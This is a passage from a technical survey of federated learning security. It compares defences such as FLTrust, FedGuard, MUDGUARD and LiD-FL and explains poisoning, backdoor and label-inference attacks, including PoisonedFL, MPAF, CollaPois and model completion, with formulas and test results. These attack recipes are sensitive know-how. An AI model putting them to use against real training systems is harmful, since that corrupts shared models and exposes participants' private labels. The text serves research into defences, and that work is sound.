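FoolsGold's performance varied widely in experiments by Mouri and colleagues. With 20 per cent of clients malicious, their attack lowered accuracy under FoolsGold by 54 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but by only 5 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. When they varied the malicious share on handwritten digits, FoolsGold did badly against few attackers, better against more, and worse again at the highest shares. Honest clients had similar data in these tests, which does not suit FoolsGold because it relies on honest clients being different.

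### FLTrust: a hundred trusted examples

In *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the server collects a small set of clean labelled examples, typically 100, called the root dataset. For a keyboard app, the company could collect these by asking its employees to type. In each round, the server trains the current model on the root dataset, just as a client would, to get its own update $u_0$.

The server then compares the direction of each client's update $u_i$ with its own and computes a trust score,

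$$t_i=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\langle u_i,u_0\rangle}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_0\|}\right\}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. If the angle exceeds 90 degrees, the cosine is negative and the score is zero, so the server ignores the update. It rescales every other update to the length of its own and takes a weighted average,

$$u=\frac{1}{\sum_j t_j}\sum_i t_i\,\frac{\|u_0\|}{\|u_i\|}\,u_i.$$

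Suppose the model has only two weights, the server's update is $(1,0)$, and three of the five clients are malicious:

| Client | Update | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | (1.6, 1.2) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Honest B | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Malicious C | (−100, 0) | −1 | 0 | ignored |
| Malicious D | (−60, 80) | −0.6 | 0 | ignored |
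| Malicious E | (7, 24) | 0.28 | 0.28 | (0.28, 0.96) |

The scores add up to 1.88, so the first coordinate of the result is $(0.8\times0.8+0.8\times0.8+0.28\times0.28)/1.88\approx0.72$, and the second is $(0.48-0.48+0.27)/1.88\approx0.14$. A plain average would have been $(-30.2,\,21.0)$, which points away from the server's update. The two honest clients alone would have given $(0.8,0)$, so the attackers turned the step slightly but did not reverse it.

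Client E does better than the others because it stays within 90 degrees of the server's update. If all three malicious clients sent what E sends, the coordinate-wise median would be $(7,24)$, the update the attackers chose, while FLTrust would return $(0.62,0.33)$. With nine such clients against the same two honest ones, FLTrust would return $(0.48,0.59)$. The attackers' influence still grows with their number, but the step can never be longer than the server's update or point against it.

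Cao and colleagues also prove a bound, stated for any number of malicious clients, on the distance between the final model and the best one. The bound assumes a strongly convex loss and that root and client data come from the same distribution. For a model with $d$ parameters and $|D_0|$ root examples, the part of the bound that remains after long training is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$. Quadrupling the root dataset halves this part, but recruiting more honest clients does not reduce it.

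The bound settles at this level only if the learning rate and the shape of the loss meet a further condition, which cannot hold in every case the theorem seems to cover. Suppose every client is malicious and sends an update almost perpendicular to the server's. Their scores are all tiny, but dividing by the sum of the scores cancels this out, so the server takes a full-length step almost perpendicular to its own update. If the attackers repeat this in every round, the model may never approach its best state. FLTrust therefore needs some honest clients, though not a majority.

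### What FLTrust achieved in tests

The experiments covered six datasets, mostly with 100 clients, all of whom took part in every round. With 20 per cent of clients malicious, FLTrust's error rate under untargeted attacks was at most 4 percentage points above that of plain averaging without an attack. These attacks included one that Cao and colleagues designed against FLTrust, in which the attacker knows everything about the system. A backdoor attack succeeded on at most 3 per cent of triggered inputs. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust's error rate was between 18 and 20 per cent under every attack, while one attack raised the error rate of median aggregation to 82 per cent.

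The largest malicious share in FLTrust's headline results is 60 per cent, well past the breakdown point of one half. At that share, on handwritten digits divided evenly among clients, FLTrust had an error rate of 4 per cent under the tailored attack, the same as plain averaging without an attack. However, digits are an easy task, and the clients had similar data.

In a harder version of the digits task, where clients' data differed, FLTrust's error rate was 5 to 6 per cent with a fifth of the clients malicious. A server that trained on the root dataset alone had an error rate of 21 per cent, so the clients' updates improved the model. In a variant of FLTrust that kept negative scores instead of setting them to zero, every attack raised the error rate to at least 90 per cent. In another variant that did not rescale updates, an attacker who enlarged a backdoored update raised the error rate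 to 94 per cent.

The server has to find root data that resemble the clients' data. In the main experiments, Cao and colleagues drew their 100 examples at random from the clients' clean data. A real server cannot do that, because it never sees those data. If a company collected root data from its employees instead, they would probably type differently from its customers. Few of them may speak a minority language, so an honest user of that language could receive a low trust score.

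Mouri and colleagues tested FLTrust on shopping records and found that accuracy fell from 73.9 to 61.9 per cent when they raised the bias of the root dataset from 0.1 to 0.7. They still found it the most consistent of the defences they compared, with up to 30 per cent of clients malicious, and recommend it where a server can collect suitable data. FLTrust cannot run without such data, so for other servers they suggest Multi-Krum if fewer than 20 per cent of clients are malicious.

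Another objection to a root dataset is that it breaks the principle that the server holds no client data. This applies if the data come from clients, but not if employees volunteer their own typing or the company pays people to label public images. In DiverseFL, a method by Prakash and colleagues, every client sends a few examples to the server, which keeps them in protected hardware. These reference data match each client better, but clients have to share some of their records, and malicious clients choose what they submit.

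### FedGuard: a test on data that every client has trained on

FedGuard needs even less trusted data than FLTrust and uses it differently. The server sends every client a few clean examples, which the client must include in its training. A model trained on an example usually predicts its label with high confidence. Jiang and colleagues expect poisoning to disturb this confidence, so the server checks how each returned model behaves on the shared examples.

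To prepare the check before training starts, the server copies the clean examples many times to form a public dataset and trains 100 practice models on it, some honestly and some with known attacks. It picks one honest model as a reference and measures two differences between it and each of the others, one in the confidence given to all the labels and one in the confidence given to the correct label. The server then trains a simple classifier on these two numbers to separate honest models from poisoned ones. During training, it applies this classifier to each client's model and averages only the models that pass.

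The server tests each model independently of the others, so the number of malicious clients does not affect the test. Instead of assuming an honest majority, the defence assumes that real attacks resemble the ones the server used to develop the test.

Jiang and colleagues trained with 30 clients, of whom up to 90 per cent were malicious. The attackers used seven different attacks in the same round. These are the accuracies, in per cent, with 90 per cent malicious and very different data on each client:

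| | Handwritten digits | Clothing | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 97.3 | 85.9 | 99.2 |
| FedGuard | 92.9 | 84.3 | 87.3 |
| FLTrust | 27.4 | 46.6 | 0.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 64.0 | 56.1 | 0.3 |

In a smaller test with eight clients, seven of them malicious, FedGuard never accepted a malicious model in ten rounds and reached 84.8 per cent accuracy on the digits.

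The comparison with FLTrust is unfair. The trusted data amounted to 0.01 per cent of each dataset, which is seven images of digits, too few to include all ten, and about five images of traffic signs for 43 classes. FLTrust received the same number, although its designers had used a root dataset of 100. FedGuard's results with so little data are impressive, but the table does not show how FLTrust would have performed with a proper root dataset.

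The 27 attackers could have dictated the median by all sending the same update. The model learned something, reaching 64 per cent, only because their updates pushed it in different directions. Seven simultaneous attacks can therefore be weaker than a single coordinated attack, though they may be more varied.

None of the seven attacks was designed to defeat FedGuard. An attacker receives the same examples as everyone else, so it could train on them properly, confirm that its model is confident about them, and plant a backdoor elsewhere. FedGuard's high success rates against known attacks do not show that it would stop this obvious attack. The experiments also do not deliberately vary how biased the trusted examples are, and without any examples the server has no test to apply.

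### MUDGUARD: a separate model for each group

*MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) needs no trusted examples because it trains a separate model for each group of clients instead of a single model for all. The server sorts the updates into groups, averages each group separately, and returns each average only to that group's members. If the sorting works, malicious clients poison only their own model. The server never has to decide which group is honest, so honest clients do not have to be the majority.

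This answers the two-camp example. Camp A receives the model at 0 and camp B receives the model at $z$, so the honest clients have the right model whichever camp they are in.

To form the groups, MUDGUARD measures how similar each pair of updates is, after subtracting a mean to reduce the effect of ordinary differences in data. It then compares each client's list of similarities to all the others, and groups clients whose lists are linked by a chain of close neighbours. Wang and colleagues prove that, if updates follow normal distributions, a distance limit below $\sqrt2$ keeps poisoned updates out of honest groups.

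The proof does not ensure that honest clients stay together. A hospital with unusual patients might end up alone, without the benefit of anyone else's data, or in a group with attackers. If grouped with attackers, it would receive a poisoned model, and they could work out its update by subtracting their own from the average. MUDGUARD adds noise to protect against this inference. An attacker can also join an honest group if its update is close enough to the honest ones. Having to stay close limits the harm it can do in one round but does not rule out harm over many.

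Wang and colleagues report that their system's accuracy under untargeted attacks was on average about 0.8 percentage points below that of plain averaging without an attack. They also report that backdoors succeeded on 0 to 5 per cent of triggered inputs, even under an attack tailored to the method. The system is designed to handle both minorities and majorities of malicious clients, and these summary figures are not for any single proportion of them.

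MUDGUARD also hides clients' updates from the servers. It splits each update into encrypted shares and spreads them over several servers, so it needs a majority of the servers, though not of the clients, to be honest. One round of training an image model took 48 seconds and 5,909 megabytes of communication, compared with about 24 seconds and 758 megabytes for ordinary federated learning. The grouping can run without the cryptography on one trusted server.

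Separate models suit a group of hospitals, each of which takes part in training and wants a model for itself. They suit a keyboard app less well, because most phones never take part in training and so belong to no group. The company has to choose which model to install on those phones, so it still has to work out which group is honest.

### Keeping a list of models

LiD-FL makes the need to choose explicit. It applies list-decodable learning, an idea from the theory of error-correcting codes. When corruption is too heavy to identify one right answer, an algorithm may still be able to produce a short list that contains it. In LiD-FL, the server keeps $q$ models and guarantees only that at least one of them is good. In each round:

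1. The server picks one model from the list at random and sends it to one randomly chosen client.
2. The client trains the model and returns an update, and the server adds the resulting model to the list, which now has $q+1$ models.
3. Every client votes for one model. Honest clients vote for the one with the lowest loss on their own data, and malicious clients vote as they please.
4. The server removes the model with the fewest votes.

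Let $\gamma$ be the honest share of clients. The list must have at least $\lfloor1/\gamma\rfloor$ models ($1/\gamma$ rounded down). For example, if 30 per cent of clients are honest, the server needs three models. During the vote there are four models. If the honest clients agree on the best one, it gets 30 per cent of the votes. To eliminate it, the attackers would have to give each of the other three at least 30 per cent, or 90 per cent in total. They have only 70 per cent, so the best model stays on the list.

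The vote protects good models but does not improve them. For that, the server has to pick the best model, which happens with probability $1/q$, and an honest client, which happens with probability $\gamma$. With the shortest permitted list, progress slows rapidly as attackers become more numerous:

| Honest share | Models on the list | Rounds that improve the best model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 25% |
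| 30% | 3 | 10% |
| 10% | 10 | 1% |

Liu and colleagues prove that, if the loss is strongly convex, the best model on the list approaches the best possible one to within a lasting error. The bound on that error is proportional to $q/\gamma$, so it is 25 times larger when 10 per cent of clients are honest than when 50 per cent are. The probability of success also falls with each extra round. They report that the method withstood malicious majorities under various attacks in image classification tests, with both simple and deeper models.

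The server needs no data, but it must know a lower limit on the share of honest clients. If it keeps three models when only 20 per cent of clients are honest, the attackers can eliminate the best model by giving each of the other three candidates more than a quarter of the votes. This weakness is serious in the case that motivates the method, because an attacker who can create identities freely can push the honest share below any limit the server assumes.

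The proof also assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution. If two groups of honest clients prefer different models, they split their votes, and the attackers can eliminate both models more easily.

At the end, each client is supposed to test the models on its own data and keep the one it prefers. A phone can test them on its owner's typing, but it has to download every model on the list. Choosing the model with the lowest loss does not protect against backdoors, because they hardly affect accuracy on ordinary text. Honest clients may therefore vote for a backdoored model and then install it.

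### Why certified ensembles need an honest majority

Training several models does not by itself make a system safe against a malicious majority. In 2021, Cao, Jia and Gong trained many models, each on a random group of $k$ clients, and had the models vote on each prediction. This ensemble gave them a certificate, a proof that a particular prediction would stay the same whatever a limited number of malicious clients did.

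A malicious client can affect only the models whose groups include it. If $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, the share of models they can affect is about

$$c=1-\left(1-\frac fn\right)^k.$$

In the worst case, all the affected models switch their votes from the leading label to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe if the leading label is ahead by more than $2c$, where $c$ is the share of models affected. With 20 malicious clients among 1,000 and ten clients per group, $c$ is about 18 per cent, so the lead has to exceed 37 percentage points. With the same number of malicious clients, Cao, Jia and Gong could certify 88 per cent of test images of handwritten digits as correctly classified.

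Even if all the models agreed, the certificate would fail once attackers could affect half of them. With groups of ten, that happens when about 7 per cent of clients are malicious. Groups of one would raise the limit to half of clients, but each model would then learn from only one client's data.

FLTrust and FedGuard report good results with malicious shares of 60 and 90 per cent, but only against the attacks they tested. A certificate covers every possible attack, including backdoors, by up to a fixed number of clients, but that number must be well below half of the total. An operator who expects many fake clients therefore cannot rely on a certificate instead of checking who joins.

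## What labelled data gives a malicious client when every client has its own

Researchers rarely argue over whether a malicious client in horizontal training has labels, since a client could not train without them. But they assume very different amounts of labelled data, from every honest client's data to none, and the amount can decide whether an attack gets past a defence. A compromised phone comes with its owner's labelled examples and a fake client does not, although both count equally when the server takes the median of clients' updates.

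### From every client's data to none

The strongest attackers know what every honest client sends. Many proofs for robust aggregation rules assume this. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) let five existing attacks use this knowledge to give them an advantage in a comparison.

A more modest attacker knows only the data of the clients it has compromised. Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, assume this for a backdoor attack called CollaPois. The attacker pools the data from its compromised clients, adds a trigger to the examples and gives these altered versions the label it wants. It then trains a backdoored model $X$ on the clean and altered examples together. Whenever the server selects a compromised client and sends it the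 current model $w$, the client returns

$$u=\psi\,(X-w),$$

where $\psi$ is a random fraction. The compromised clients all pull towards the same model, while honest clients with different data pull in scattered directions. Lai and colleagues report that compromising 0.5 per cent of clients was enough to backdoor the models of 15 per cent of honest clients, with a success rate above 70 per cent, despite robust aggregation. That share is still 50 times the ceiling that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed for model poisoning on phones. Honest clients whose data resembled the attacker's were at the greatest risk.

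Other studies also give the attacker a small auxiliary labelled set. In *Badfu* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is typically one of five organisations. Most of its data have the target label, which is the one it wants the backdoor to produce, and it also has a few examples of every class. It trains on some triggered examples with the target label and others with their correct labels. The correctly labelled examples cancel the backdoor. After training, the attacker asks the server to remove their influence, as privacy law may entitle it to do, and the backdoor appears.

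Lu and colleagues consider it practical to assume that the attacker has an auxiliary set, and say the attacker can draw it from its own data. This works only if those data include every class. A hospital that treats only one group of diseases would have to get examples of the others elsewhere.

An attacker with only fake clients may have no data at all. In MPAF, an attack that Cao and Gong published in 2022, each fake client sends

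$$u=\lambda\,(w'-w),$$

where $w'$ is a model with random weights and $\lambda$ is a large number, such as a million. The formula is almost the same as for CollaPois, but the attacker needs labelled data to build $X$ and none to build $w'$. Pulling the model towards random weights can ruin it for everyone. To make it give one particular wrong answer, the attacker has to know which weights produce that answer, and it normally learns this by training on examples.

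### Label flipping

Label flipping is the simplest attack that uses a client's own labels. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, a common rule replaces each label $y$ with $9-y$. Images of a 3 get the label 6 and vice versa, and no label stays the same because 9 is odd. The client then runs the normal training software.

Suppose the model gives an image of a 3 a probability of 0.98 for "3" and 0.01 for "6". For the usual classification loss, the gradient with respect to the model's ten output scores is the list of probabilities, minus 1 at the labelled class. Its length is about 0.02 if the image is correctly labelled "3" and 1.4 if it is falsely labelled "6". The false label therefore makes the gradient about 60 times as long, and a training step on it lowers the score for "3" and raises the score for "6".

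This makes label flipping powerful once the model is accurate, but also easy to notice. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore let their attacker adjust the amount of mislabelled data to get past the server's robust rule.

A client can flip labels only on examples it has. One that holds only 3s and 8s can train the model to classify 3s as 6s and 8s as 1s, but it has no 4s to mislabel. It can assign any of the ten labels to its images, but it directly attacks only those two digits. To cover all ten, the attacker needs compromised clients that together hold examples of every digit.

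Backdoors that rely on relabelling have a similar limit. Lu and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants X-rays with a hidden pattern classified as low-risk. If the hospital had only low-risk X-rays, it could not train the model to classify high-risk ones as low-risk when the pattern is present, so their attacker needs examples from every class even though it already has plenty with the target label.

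### Estimating what a robust rule will accept

Model poisoners can also use labelled data to find out what honest updates look like. They train honestly on the data they control, then send the most harmful update that could still pass as honest. The supplement to the 2025 conference version of *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* gives the steps for several such attacks.

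One of them, "A Little Is Enough", computes the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the honest updates in each coordinate $j$, and sends $\mu_j+0.74\,\sigma_j$. Every coordinate is then well within the ordinary range, but all the malicious clients err in the same direction. Another attack, Min-Max, keeps the malicious update's distance from every honest update no greater than the largest distance between any two honest updates. A 2021 attack by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr targets a specific aggregation rule. It adds a multiple of a harmful vector to the honest mean, and searches for the largest multiple that the rule will accept.

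All of this depends on a good estimate of the honest updates. If the attacker has data from $k$ randomly chosen clients, its estimate of the honest mean is off by roughly $1/\sqrt k$ of the distance between a typical honest update and the mean. The error is about a fifth of that distance with 25 clients and the whole distance with one. With only one client's data, the attacker also can't measure how much honest updates vary, because that takes at least two updates.

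Capturing more clients does not remove the error caused by skewed data. If all the captured phones hold 3s and 8s, their updates vary less than honest updates do in general, and their mean differs from the honest mean. The attacker may then be too cautious or send an update that looks like an outlier to the server.

Xie and colleagues tested attackers that have no captured clients and instead reconstruct training data from the first 40 global models. A classifier trained on the reconstructed digits misclassified only 9.9 per cent of real ones, so the data were fairly realistic. But when the server used the median, an attack by Fang and colleagues using these data left the final error rate at 4.7 per cent, the same as with no attack, compared with 8.4 per cent when the attacker saw every honest update. When the server used FLTrust, the error rate under the Min-Max attack was 3.7 per cent with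 reconstructed data and 12.6 per cent with full knowledge.

### A generator trained on a few clients' data

*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) proposes a hybrid attacker that compromises a few real clients and adds fake ones. The attacker trains an image generator on the compromised clients' examples, one label at a time, and uses it to produce a varied set of labelled images for the fake clients. In each round, the attacker picks 25 fake clients, computes honest updates from their synthetic images, and uses those updates to run the 2021 attack.

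They tested this on CIFAR-10, divided among 1,000 clients with different mixes of classes. The server sampled 25 clients per round. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when about 10 per cent of all clients were malicious. The fake clients without data used the MPAF attack.

| Malicious clients | Median | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum | Norm bounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 fake, no data | 27.0 | 39.8 | 1.3 | 26.3 |
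| 5 captured, 106 fake with copies of their data | 11.0 | 9.6 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| 1 captured, 110 fake with generated data | 42.5 | 54.2 | 35.2 | 29.4 |
| 5 captured, 106 fake with generated data | 42.6 | 55.8 | 47.8 | 34.1 |
| 100 captured | 43.0 | 55.8 | 49.3 | 37.1 |

The gain is largest under Multi-Krum, which easily rejected the fake clients' huge updates but accepted ones modelled on honest behaviour. Data from a single client raised the loss from 1.3 to 35.2 points. That client had no cats, frogs or trucks and only one aeroplane, which the generator memorised. These gaps in the data hardly mattered under the median or the trimmed mean, but under Multi-Krum an attacker with five clients' data did 13 points more damage.

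Copying the captured data to the fake clients was worse for the attacker than having no data under three of the four rules. Mozaffari and colleagues attribute the weak results to the similarity of the copied clients' updates, which leaves the attacker little room to search for a harmful update that the server will accept. A misleading picture of honest clients can therefore weaken an attack that relies on such a picture.

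The hybrid attack is also much cheaper than capturing 100 clients, if, as Mozaffari and colleagues assume, a hijacked device costs a dollar and one in a hundred runs the target app. Capturing 100 clients would then cost $10,000, while capturing five would cost $500 and the other hijacked devices would serve as fakes. The fakes would still have to get past any attestation.

The damage also varies greatly with the task. On handwriting from 3,400 people, when the server combined updates by taking their median and 10 per cent of clients were malicious, fake clients without data lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, and a hybrid attacker with four captured clients lowered it by 4.7.

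Xie and colleagues tested a version of the same 2021 attack on CIFAR-10 and found it far weaker. Their attacker saw every honest update and controlled about 17 per cent of clients, but raised the error rate under Multi-Krum by only 10 points, compared with 49 for the 100 captured clients in the table. Their clients' data were closer to uniform, which makes an attack harder and probably explains part of the difference.

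### Pushing in one direction for thousands of rounds

In the same study, Xie and colleagues designed PoisonedFL, an attack for fake clients that have no data, know nothing about honest clients and do not know which defence the server uses. The fake clients see only the global models that the server sends to every participant.

They argue that earlier attacks partly cancel their own effects. Under MPAF, the malicious update for a weight changes sign whenever the global weight passes its value in the random model. In a test with digits, more than 35 per cent of the signs changed from one round to the next, so the attack lowered many weights that it had raised the round before.

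If a defence lets through a push of length $\delta$ in each of 6,000 rounds, pushes in independent random directions add up to only about $\sqrt{6000}\,\delta\approx77\delta$. Pushes in the same direction add up to $6{,}000\,\delta$, minus whatever the honest clients undo.

PoisonedFL therefore chooses a random direction once and keeps it. The attacker draws a vector $r$ in which each entry is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. In round $t$ every fake client sends

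$$u_t=\lambda_t\,(v_t\odot r),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The signs in $r$ decide which weights go up and which go down. The vector $v_t$ has length 1 and no negative entries, and it sets the relative size of each change, while the number $\lambda_t$ sets the overall length.

To set the relative sizes, the attacker looks at the last change in the global model, $g_{t-1}$, and subtracts its own previous update, scaled to the same length:

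$$v_t\;\propto\;\left|\,g_{t-1}-\|g_{t-1}\|\,\frac{u_{t-1}}{\|u_{t-1}\|}\,\right|.$$

The remainder is a rough estimate of the honest updates, obtained without any data. Using its absolute values makes the fake updates large in the same entries as the honest ones.

The length is $\lambda_t=c_t\,\|g_{t-1}\|$. To choose the factor $c_t$, the attacker tests whether its recent updates had any effect. It counts the weights that have moved in the direction given by $r$ over about 50 rounds. If the server had discarded all the malicious updates, each weight would match with probability one half. For a model with a million weights, the count would average 500,000 with a standard deviation of 500, so a match of 50.12 per cent is significant at the 1 per cent level. If the count is significant, the attacker keeps $c_t$. Otherwise it assumes that the server filtered out its updates and reduces $c_t$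 by 30 per cent. The factor starts at 8 and never goes below 0.5.

### Results against eight defences

In the main experiments, Xie and colleagues added 240 fake clients to 1,200 honest ones. They call this 20 per cent, but it is about 17 per cent of all clients. The server sampled a tenth of the clients per round, for between 6,000 and 10,000 rounds. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent, where random guessing gives 90:

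| Defence | No attack | Strongest attack with full knowledge | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 34.8 | 45.0 | 34.8 | 90.0 |
| Median | 34.5 | 54.6 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 34.7 | 53.5 | 67.7 | 90.0 |
| Norm bounding | 35.0 | 62.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| FLTrust | 34.8 | 46.5 | 34.0 | 88.8 |
| FLAME | 37.5 | 43.3 | 37.0 | 80.1 |
| FLCert | 37.9 | 40.0 | 61.6 | 90.0 |
| FLDetector | 34.5 | 90.0 | 34.5 | 90.0 |

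FLAME groups clients by the angles between their models and removes suspicious groups. FLCert is a certified voting ensemble of ten models. FLDetector looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round. PoisonedFL's clients are perfectly consistent, so FLDetector classified them all as honest.

PoisonedFL caused a higher error rate than every other attack in 32 of the 40 combinations of five datasets and eight defences. It was weaker on the shopping records, where it raised the error rate under FLAME only from 12 to 28 per cent and did less damage to the trimmed mean than Fang and colleagues' attack with full knowledge. With 60 fake clients on CIFAR-10, it still broke every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

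The FLTrust result is striking because the defence had withstood a malicious majority in its designers' tests, and the server here again had 100 clean examples for CIFAR-10. On the shopping records, the average share of trust was 0.008 for a malicious update and 0.007 for an honest one. An equal share among the 144 clients in each round would be 0.007, so FLTrust hardly distinguished between malicious and honest updates.

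Xie and colleagues also tried defences designed against this attack. A server can look for clients whose updates keep the same signs, but the attacker can escape detection by reversing about 8 per cent of the signs at random and making those entries tiny. The server can also look for clients with identical updates, but this fails once the attacker adds enough noise.

These results show that attackers without labels can do serious damage if they can create enough clients. Xie and colleagues tested fake-client shares of about 1 to 17 per cent, whereas Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.01 per cent realistic for model poisoning on phones. Xie and colleagues also acknowledge that fake clients would be harder to inject in a cross-silo system, where organisations verify one another. As with the XFED malware, an attacker with few clients in a large population would also miss most of the global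 models it needs.

### Why an invented update can be worse than invented data

A fake client that can send anything is Byzantine, while a client that flips labels and then trains normally is only a data poisoner. Farhadkhani and colleagues showed in 2024 that the guarantees against the two are similar for the loss on the honest clients' training data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) proves that the guarantees can differ for new data.

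They measure uniform stability, which is the most that the expected loss on any test example can change when one of an honest client's training examples changes. A model that depends heavily on single examples may do well on its training data and poorly elsewhere. Uniform stability is an upper limit on the expected gap between the loss on training data and the loss on new data.

The proof concerns convex losses and a rule called SMEA, which averages the $n-f$ updates that agree best, in the sense that their largest variance in any direction is smallest. Malicious clients worsen the stability figure by an amount of the order of

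$$\frac{f}{n-f}\ \text{ for data poisoning},\qquad\text{and at least}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}}\ \text{ for Byzantine clients if } f\ge \frac n3 .$$

Both expressions are multiplied by the same factor, which grows with the number of training steps. With 40 malicious clients out of 100, the expression for data poisoning is 0.67 and the other is 1.41. With 49, they are 0.96 and 4.95. The expression for data poisoning stays below 1 as long as honest clients are in the majority, while the other grows rapidly as the malicious share approaches half.

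An example from the proof shows part of the reason. Suppose 15 clients train a model with one weight, the loss allows gradients between $-C$ and $C$, and five of the ten honest clients send $C$ while the other five send $-C$. If the five malicious clients computed their gradients from data, they would have to stay within the same range, but Byzantine clients can all send $2C$. SMEA then selects them together with the honest clients that sent $C$, because these ten values have a variance of $C^2/4$, compared with $C^2$ for the ten honest ones. Their average is $1.5C$, which is outside the range of gradients that any dataset could produce.

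Byzantine clients can also react to what they see during training, whereas a data poisoner has to fix its dataset before training starts. In the proof, the Byzantine clients watch the honest clients' messages and change their updates when a single honest example changes, so that training goes in the opposite direction.

Boudou and colleagues have no matching lower bound for $f<n/3$. In a simulation with 15 clients and one to seven attackers, Byzantine clients harmed generalisation more at every number of attackers, but it remains open whether the rates differ in general or only by a constant factor. The Byzantine attackers in the proof also see all communication, whereas PoisonedFL's fake clients do not.

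### What a server can check

Boudou and colleagues recommend zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a client prove it computed its update from a dataset it committed to earlier, without revealing the data. A Byzantine client could then attack only by poisoning its data. The proofs would rule out MPAF and PoisonedFL in their present form, because the updates in those attacks do not come from any dataset. They would not stop label flipping, because they do not show that the client's labels are true.

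The cap on each client's examples that Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest has the opposite weakness, because it limits data poisoners but not clients that never train. Defences that compare updates apply to both, but PoisonedFL suggests that they should also limit how far the model drifts over many rounds, not just what each round contributes. Even that may not be enough. When Xie and colleagues reset the model's total change to a fixed length, the error rate fell but remained high, because the attacker still determined the direction of the change.

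A server with a small root dataset could notice that a model's accuracy has fallen to the level of random guessing and restore an earlier copy, but the same check would miss a backdoor. Xie and colleagues expect an operator to abandon a model that guesses at random, so their attack is a way of denying service.

Label flipping and most backdoors need labelled examples, and how hard these are to get depends on the task. In keyboard prediction, the label is simply the next word, so even a fake client can invent examples for a backdoor. Convincing X-rays are harder to invent, so an attacker would have to capture a hospital's data or, as Mozaffari and colleagues point out, find public images that resemble them.

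## Vertical federated learning: the case that a few known labels are enough

A passive party in vertical training starts with fewer labels than any client that trains on real data. The wearables company holds its customers' activity records, but only the insurer knows which customers it approved. Some researchers argue that withholding the labels does little to protect the insurer. In their experiments, passive parties that already knew a few dozen labels recovered most of the others, and in some systems they needed no known labels. A party that has worked out the labels can plant a backdoor even though it cannot change them.

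### How a gradient can reveal a label

The most direct leak occurs in systems that have no trained classifier. Each party's local model produces one score per class, and the active party adds up these scores to get totals $s_1,\dots,s_C$. The softmax function converts the totals to probabilities, $p_c=e^{s_c}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$. As in the label-flipping example, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to the totals is the list of these probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the true class $y$.

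Because the totals are plain sums, the gradient with respect to one party's scores equals the gradient with respect to the totals. Without encryption, the active party returns this gradient to that party for every training example.

Suppose the model gives three classes the probabilities $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and the second class is the true one. The passive party receives

$$(0.7,\,0.2,\,0.1)-(0,\,1,\,0)=(0.7,\,-0.8,\,0.1).$$

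A probability is always between 0 and 1, so only the entry for the true class can be negative. The party can read the label from the sign, even when the model's prediction is poor.

*Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning* (Fu, Zhang et al., 2022) recovered every training label this way on all six of its datasets. The attack doesn't work on new examples, because the active party sends no gradients at prediction time. But the attacker can train its own model on the recovered labels and use it to label new examples.

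The active party can disrupt this attack with little loss of model accuracy. On CIFAR-10, adding a small amount of random noise to the gradients cut the attack's accuracy from 100 to 49 per cent, while the federated model's accuracy stayed at 83 per cent. Adding noise and also withholding some gradient entries cut the attack's accuracy to 39 per cent and lowered the model's by about one point.

### What a trained classifier and encryption hide

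A trained classifier mixes the gradient entries together before the passive party sees them. Suppose the classifier is a single linear layer, and $W_c$ is the list of weights it uses to compute the score of class $c$ from the party's embedding $e$. The party then receives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial e}=\sum_c p_c W_c - W_y.$$

The entries of this vector correspond to the entries of the embedding and no longer to classes. The party does not know the weights, so it cannot infer the label from a negative entry.

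The gradients still reveal some information about the labels, particularly when there are only two classes. If $y$ is 0 or 1, the formula simplifies to $(p_1-y)(W_1-W_0)$. Every gradient lies along the same line, and gradients for the two classes point in opposite directions, so the party can sort its examples into two groups without knowing the weights. It then has to work out which label each group has, perhaps from the fact that insurers refuse fewer people than they approve. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier attacks on two-class models that use the direction or length of each gradient.

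In the system that Liu and colleagues studied, the parties hide the gradients for individual examples with homomorphic encryption, which lets them calculate with numbers they cannot read. The passive party computes the gradient of its own weights in encrypted form and adds a random mask. A trusted third party decrypts the result. The passive party then subtracts the mask and learns only the average gradient over a batch of examples.

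### Model completion

The main attack by Fu and colleagues works even if the active party has a trained classifier, because it relies on the passive party's own local model. Training adjusts that model so that its embeddings help predict the labels. Examples with the same label therefore tend to have similar embeddings, and the attacker needs only a few labelled examples to match each group of embeddings to its label.

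The attack has four steps:

1. The passive party follows the protocol until training ends.
2. It adds a new classification layer on top of its local model.
3. It tunes the combined model on its few labelled examples. It also lets the model guess labels for the unlabelled examples and trains on those guesses.
4. It runs the finished model on all its records to predict their labels.

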